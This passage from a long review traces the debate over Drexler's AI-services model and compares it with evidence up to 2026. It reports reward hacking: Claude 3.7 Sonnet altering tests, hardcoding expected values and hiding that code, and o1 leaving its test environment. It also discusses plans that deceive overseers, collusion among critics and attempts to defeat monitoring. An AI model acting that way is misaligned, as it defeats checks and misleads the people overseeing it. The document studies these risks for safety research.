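Ngo's third claim, which he held less confidently, is that technical researchers should focus on unbounded agents even if services come first. Someone will eventually be able to build such agents, and he expected them to overtake the services because they would have a more efficient internal structure and try harder to improve themselves. He didn't want to rely on global coordination to prevent this, because people are generally bad at it.

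Ngo supported the claim with arithmetic. If the risk of catastrophe from agents is 50%, research that cuts it by a tenth removes 5 percentage points. If the risk from services is 5%, research that cuts it by nine tenths removes only 4.5 points. He made an exception for the case where research on services is much more tractable, which matters because the two totals are so close. If the same effort could cut the risk from agents by only 8%, it would remove 4 points, and services would be the better target.

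Shah objected that nobody was proposing to work on services in a world that already had more powerful agents. He cared about which came first. If services did, it would be reasonable to make them safe and then use them to prevent or control agents. Confining an agent to a restricted environment, or having a strong AI supervise it, would be much more likely to work in a world that already had very capable services. Most research would help in only one of these worlds, so researchers should ask how likely each is.

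This plan needs both powerful services and very good global coordination. Ngo asked how likely Shah thought that was. Shah said "maybe something like 5%", but immediately called the number completely made up, since he had no precise idea of what would count as either condition. He added that he didn't think everyone was doomed in the other 95%. The figure mostly reflected uncertainty about which world people would end up in, and different worlds call for different actions.

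Ngo also calculated that if agents are ten times as dangerous as services, and the chance that anyone ever builds them is more than 10%, then agents are the bigger threat. Shah granted the arithmetic but pointed out that no risk can exceed 100%, so agents can be ten times as dangerous only if services are fairly safe, with a risk of 10% or less. He also noted that one person was working on the services model, compared with tens or hundreds working on agents, so one could want more work on services without thinking them the most likely or most dangerous outcome.

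Ngo argued that an agent would improve itself because doing so helps with almost any goal, whereas services improve only as fast as cautious, slow humans tell them to. Shah agreed that this made faster self-improvement by agents more likely, but he didn't think the effect was huge. He argued that people weren't being cautious and slow about AI development in 2019, because they were confident that it wasn't dangerous, and that they might feel the same about the basic building blocks of services.

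### Wei Dai and the period of preparation

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, raised a different problem in the comments on Shah's summary. Section 32 of Drexler's report argues that a world with superintelligent services could protect itself against hostile agents. Teams of services would compete to design attacks and defences in simulations that favoured the attacker. Governments or others would then deploy the winning defences, with ample resources and continuing surveillance, before any dangerous agent existed. Drexler calls this "unopposed preparation".

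Dai asked why there would be any such period. As soon as the services existed, someone could combine several of them into an agent, or pay for services to design one. Drexler expected little demand for such an agent, but Dai thought the chance to take over the world before the defences were ready would be a compelling motive for many people.

Shah suspected that Drexler would say a quickly built agent couldn't take over the world because it wouldn't be much more capable than the services around it. Dai found this hard to reconcile with section 32. If agents are no more capable than services, ordinary police and armies equipped with services could deal with them, and the long preparation it describes would be unnecessary. The best explanation Dai could find was Drexler's remark that agents, unlike services, would require "conceptual breakthroughs", but Dai couldn't see why they would. When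 asked whether he understood it himself, Shah doubted that he could ever confidently say he did.

His own argument was that every technique then available for building AI produced systems that optimise over a bounded period. He thought it was quite unclear how to get very long-term planning from those techniques, and much easier to connect bounded services so that together they could do what an agent does. The one plausible exception he saw was powerful reinforcement learning in a very complex environment, which might produce a long-term planner because nothing else would do well there.

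Dai replied that it was also unclear how to use current techniques for many of the things comprehensive services would have to do, and asked why long-term planning should arrive last. Shah shared Drexler's intuition that planning was hard in a more fundamental way, but said he didn't really know why he had that intuition.

### A plan to cure cancer

Shah described how two bounded services could do an agent's work. A plan maker spends an hour producing a plan, then stops. A plan executor takes a plan in progress, carries out the next step and stops. Both are services by his definition, and together they can take on almost any long task. Shah at first said the combination wouldn't have convergent instrumental subgoals.

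Dai asked what would happen if someone told the plan maker to cure cancer. If it scores each plan by how few people will have cancer in thirty years, a plan that kills everyone gets a perfect score. A plan that also deceives whoever might interfere is more likely to reach its last step, so it scores better. The one-hour limit restricts only how long the plan maker searches, not what the plan does over the next thirty years. The executor then carries out the deception as a series of small, bounded jobs.

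A person who read the plan could reject it. But Dai imagined someone in a hurry who had optimised the planner to produce plans for machines and removed the part that makes plans readable to humans.

Shah conceded the point: "I definitely said the wrong thing there." He now said that the dangerous subgoals were still present, but "one level up", in the plan and not in the service that wrote it. He felt that this made them easier to deal with, though he couldn't really say why. Later he gave a partial reason. People can inspect a plan and test it against a model that predicts what humans would approve of, while an opaque agent may have no separate plan to inspect. He admitted that this didn't clearly solve any major problem.

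Shah then listed the sections of the report that he thought supported Drexler. Dai replied that most of them supported only the claim that agents wouldn't come *earlier* than services, whereas the period of preparation requires agents to come well after services. Shah agreed that this was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough that everyone should believe his position.

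### Which services arrive first

Dai also doubted that a world of services would be safe without any agents in it. Many harmful services, such as those that design new weapons, need only be good at narrow technical problems, while many protective services need broad judgement. Dai was thinking especially of "human safety problems", the term used in the comments for the ways that people's own values and judgement may fail when AI changes their circumstances very quickly. If narrow problem solvers come first, the harmful services will arrive before the protective ones.

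Ngo's post originally ended by recommending research to make the services model more likely. After Dai made this argument, Ngo withdrew the recommendation and said only that the model was valuable as a research agenda.

Shah was more hopeful. He thought developers could build services to estimate how disruptive a new technology would be, or to look for people's blind spots. Dai asked how anyone would build a service that estimates disruption, since there is little training data on disruptive technologies and the past may be a poor guide to the next one. Dai argued that a narrow system would probably miss whatever was new, and that a general reasoner capable enough for the task would already have produced many risky technologies and made many of the separate services redundant. When asked whether he could explain how to do it, Shah said "Not really." He was relying on the general observation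 that AI systems keep managing more complex tasks, and he agreed with the rest of what Dai had said.

Dai's ordering is plausible but not certain, because some protective work is also narrow and technical, such as finding security holes in software before attackers do. As Dai said, predictions about the safety of such a world need very wide error bars until people know which services come first.

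### Task decomposition

Both exchanges ended on task decomposition, which means splitting a hard task into smaller ones that separate systems can do. Ngo thought that systems able to do arbitrary tasks might have to operate over arbitrarily long periods, unless the tasks could be split up. Shah replied, "Agreed that decomposability is the crux." He described the services model to Dai as a tree, in which a large question branches into smaller ones until each is simple enough for an existing service. When Dai doubted that bounded services could police the world against agents, Shah replied that "be the police" sounds like a job for an agent, but that people may be able to split it into subtasks that don't.

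The cancer example shows that it matters how people divide the work. If they separate planning from execution, one component still does the dangerous search over thirty-year plans. No component has to search over plans for the whole world if they divide the work by subject, so that one service looks for drug targets, another designs molecules and a third analyses trials. Drexler describes medical research in roughly this way in section 28, with people allocating the money and supervising the experiments. He treats anyone who hands the whole job to one agent as a reckless actor. The remaining issue is how much performance people lose by choosing the safer division.

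Peter McCluskey reviewed the report in *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), on his blog Bayesian Investor. He estimated that having people check each subtask might delay a cure for cancer by hours or by months, compared with an agent working alone. He thought most people would accept such a delay in return for less risk, but the example was close enough to a real temptation to worry him. He was about 50% confident that the services model and normal vigilance by developers would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe. In his view, one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis was the assumption that relatively responsible organisations would have comprehensive services well before anyone else had equally powerful AI.

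In *How lumpy AI services?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) compared the expectation of huge unified agents with Marx's prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant firms. He pointed out that economists have long studied why firms make some things themselves and buy others. Firms tend to do better making things themselves when the work needs close coordination with their main decisions, or when a useful contract is hard to write. Otherwise smaller firms are usually more efficient, which is why most scholars don't expect unregulated firms to become enormous. Hanson thought that Shah, Ngo and McCluskey were too ready to treat this history as irrelevant to AI.

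The comparison is useful because it replaces one big question with many small ones about particular tasks, but it doesn't always support Drexler. Writing an essay, Ngo's example, needs close coordination and would be hard to put into a contract, so by Hanson's rule one system should do all of it. The size of firms is also limited partly by the difficulty of managing people, which may not apply to a single trained network.

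In his August *Book Review*, Scott Alexander welcomed the report as a new vision after several years of dense and less interesting work on AI risk, though he found that its claims all started to sound the same.

McCluskey also proposed a test. If Drexler was right about modularity, the software that drives a self-driving car should contain more than ten independently trained machine-learning modules, and if he was wrong, fewer than ten. McCluskey looked briefly for the answer but couldn't find it.

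## How the predictions fared from 2020 to 2026

About two years after posting his summary, Shah reviewed it. He hadn't reread Drexler's report and suspected he would now disagree with many of its framings, but he ranked it among the top twenty things AI alignment research had produced.

Shah agreed even more strongly with his old objection about learning. In 2019 he had also suggested that training would discourage breakouts, because early attempts would fail. He now described how a system could break out without anyone seeing a failed attempt. A system that planned to engineer a pandemic could start by reading genetics textbooks and act only once it was confident of success. It would have to learn first, as Drexler had rightly said, but the learning might look like ordinary study.

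Shah also restated his forecast about integration in a form that is easier to check. He said that for any task, there is some level of data, computing power and model size at which a single integrated system trained end to end beats a structured one, at least on cases like those in its training. Below that level the structured system usually wins, and the level rises with the difficulty of the task. Developers should therefore use integrated systems for tasks whose threshold they can reach and structured ones for harder tasks. As computing power grows, integrated systems take over the older tasks while people attempt new, harder ones with structured systems. Shah expected this to continue until AI was a little past human level, and didn't know what would happen after that.

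On this version, Shah expects structured systems to do the hardest work at any given time, so finding that they do doesn't count against him. A better test is whether single models take over tasks that used to need a structured system.

### Drexler's update

Drexler revisited his report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. OpenAI had published GPT-2, an early language model, a month after the report came out, and the technology had since diverged far from anything he had anticipated. He still thought his abstract model fitted the facts quite well.

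Drexler had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, but one language model could provide many services, and developers could adapt it to a particular job with some extra training or just a prompt. He concluded that general capabilities can support focused roles. "Service" still describes what such a system does, but part of what made services look safe is lost. A network trained only to translate would know a lot about the world but would have practised only translation, whereas a general model prompted to translate can also write a business plan if the next prompt asks for one.

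Drexler saw the danger in this and called the news from language models "far from reassuring". He thought the models had no goals of their own but could imitate all kinds of people and, with the wrong prompt, play the part of an AI that plans to conquer the world.

He also said that language models "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that an agent would be more complex than a collection of services, because they suggested how a single system could have very broad abilities. He thought general agentic systems might be "more directly accessible" than he had believed, and he now considered it likely that people would develop them.

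Drexler still thought that building a powerful unitary agent was strictly riskier and more difficult than building an equally capable organisation of task-focused agents, and he knew of no persuasive argument that the unitary agent would be more valuable. He called such an organisation an open agency. Some of its models compete to propose solutions, and others compete to find flaws in them. The critics keep no memory of earlier rounds, which makes it hard for them to collude with the proposers. In Wei Dai's cancer example, a plan that killed everyone would have to get past several critics looking for that sort of flaw.

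The protection depends on how much the critics differ from the proposers. Drexler noted that developers can make models diverse through training and prompting. But if a company builds every role from the same language model, the critics may well miss the proposers' mistakes.

Commenters on the update suggested buyers who would value a unitary agent more than services. Services can do everything the productive economy needs, but someone who only wants to get richer might pay a great deal for an agent that earns money in any way it can, with hardly any supervision. Armies might want a unified system because it reacts faster than an organisation of services and acts consistently across fronts. One reply was that military engineers test what they deploy, and a self-modifying system would fail such a test because it might change afterwards. This is a good argument against self-modification, but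 a fixed system could still give an army speed and consistency.

### Predicting text and taking actions

The computer scientist Boaz Barak used the same language models to answer Gwern's essay. He argued that training a model to predict static data is hard to beat as a way of turning computing power into intelligence, though he didn't deny that agents are useful or that people would build them. He described even GPT-3.5 as an "intelligence forklift", a text predictor whose training had used 99.9% of the computing power, with a light adapter on top that made it a useful chatbot.

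The most capable general systems of the time had learned nearly everything from text they had no part in choosing. This was a serious problem for Gwern's claim that tools would be less intelligent than agents.

Gwern's claim about the market did much better. When another commenter said that language models showed a surprising lack of agency, Gwern replied that people had started turning them into agents almost at once. Gwern said someone had connected OpenAI's model to a command line within weeks of its release in June 2020. Companies soon gave their models access to the internet, and then plugins and virtual machines for writing and running code. The commenter answered that a model will use a tool it is given, but shows no drive to change the world and stops after each reply. These claims are compatible, since Gwern was talking about taking actions and the commenter about having long-term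 goals.

Learning by acting has since become more important. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) attributed gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works well there because a computer can check the answers. So Barak was right about where the general knowledge came from, but Gwern's second argument looks stronger now than when GPT-3.5 came out. In 2023, Drexler said he was somewhat reassured that models could pick up human-like skills with little or no learning through action, but that remark now looks dated.

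### One model in many roles

Shah's forecast about generality has held up better than Drexler's original vision of specialised systems. By 2026 developers were using the same general models for software, machine-learning research and cybersecurity, and researchers were testing them on political science.

But their abilities are uneven. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can handle, and expects that length to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than those the political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

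The unevenness comes partly from what companies are aiming at. Reed (2026) argued in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the industry, once distinguished by its search for general intelligence, had since converged on coding and AI research. Drexler's claim that optimisation narrows a system therefore holds in a weaker form, since developers start with a general model and then work hardest on improving a few valuable skills.

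Deployed systems also have parts. When METR tests a model, it adds a scaffold, ordinary software that gives the model tools and runs the loop in which it acts, receives the result and acts again. Developers can put several models in such a loop and give each a different job. But this modularity is weaker than the kind in Drexler's report. He wanted people to limit the information available to a service by restricting its inputs. Developers can withhold the details of a particular case from a general model, but it has already learned chemistry, law and programming.

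The scaffold supports Dai's doubt that agents would need a conceptual breakthrough. A language model in a loop with some tools is very close to a planner connected to an executor, and people built it with ordinary engineering. These agents don't meet Drexler's full definition of an AGI agent, because people still give them tasks that end. But they make it hard to believe that there would be a long gap between having very capable services and being able to assemble an agent from them.

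### How long a task an agent can finish

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), says that companies build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that agents might "join the workforce" that year.

The usual measure of their progress is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. Newsroom America reported that in November 2026 METR added tasks that take people far longer than those in its original set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities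 are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Their success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes. On tasks that take a person between an hour and a half and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

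METR's definition of a task bears on the crux that Shah, Ngo and Dai had agreed on, whether people can split long tasks into short ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand workers could each do one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Ngo had said much the same about writing his post. Rising horizons therefore mean that single agents are getting better at the work that is hardest to divide among services, though a designer might still be able to divide some of it.

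The trend is more reliable than the exact figures. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 10-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. METR itself warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

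Real work also looks much harder than the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from the models' benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam criticised extrapolations rather than METR's direct measurements, but METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that agents do worse on messy ones. An AI chief executive of the sort Ngo described would face very messy tasks, so a long horizon on problems with checkable answers is weak evidence of how close such a system is.

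Yudkowsky and Soares think training AI systems to be more effective also makes them more driven. One of their examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025. When a programming task came with tests, the model sometimes changed the tests or wrote code that returned the expected values without solving the general problem. Users reported that it sometimes hid this code in other files. In another example, OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

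Both cases expose a gap in Drexler's argument that training removes any computation that doesn't help with the task, though neither involves a goal that outlasts the task. Returning the expected values helps a great deal if developers judge the result by the tests. METR has also investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is a further reason to doubt that giving an agent a bounded task limits how it behaves.

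### Who automates the research

Drexler's central prediction was that AI would speed up AI research without any system having to rewrite itself. In 2023 he wrote that strong recursive improvement in basic research had not yet occurred. By late 2026 there was good evidence that it had begun.

The broadest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found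 most informative. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

A smaller experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used only one task, and it measured the gain from a better model rather than from having AI at all.

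Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested a more demanding part of research, choosing which experiments to run. The model under test designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, did the programming. On eight open-ended problems, Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert with less than half the experimental computing power, a 2.3-fold efficiency advantage with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run. Sherburn separated the two roles to keep programming skill from affecting the result, but the arrangement also shows that an AI researcher can work well through a fairly narrow channel to another system, which gives some support to Drexler's view that research divides into services.

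Models did much worse at work that depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reported that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, and they were weak at picking questions in political science.

The failure on evaluations gives some support to Dai's worry that narrow problem solvers would arrive before protective services. Designing tests for dangerous abilities is protective work, and models are still poor at it while they improve quickly at tasks with checkable answers. This is only one example, but the reason is general, since reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as with a new research direction.

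Drexler was right about AI automating research but less accurate about which kind of AI would do it. He expected services to automate research before anyone had powerful general agents, but companies are using general agents to do it and selling much the same models to the public for other jobs.

### Human checks

Karnofsky and Gwern both expected people to gradually drop their reviews, and this may go furthest in AI research. Mowshowitz quoted Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year.

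Drexler was comfortable with basic research proceeding with little human guidance, as long as people guided the applications. The extrapolation is a forecast and does not show that people have already given up control. While models remain poor at choosing research questions, people still have a good deal to decide.

Companies also monitor their own agents, as Drexler had recommended for services. METR has tested the internal monitoring systems at OpenAI and Anthropic by trying to defeat them. Such monitoring can keep up with fast agents better than a person who approves each step, but it has to detect a bad action before the damage is done.

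This evidence concerns research and programming, so it barely tests Shah's weak expectation that people would keep making nearly all important decisions. A commenter on Drexler's update described how competition could prove him wrong. If one country automates slightly more of its military than another, the second needs to be able to match it, and the process ends with both able to automate everything.

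This is Gwern's argument about firms applied to armies. It is strongest for the fast, tactical decisions that Drexler already expected people to delegate, and weaker for choices that leaders have months to make.
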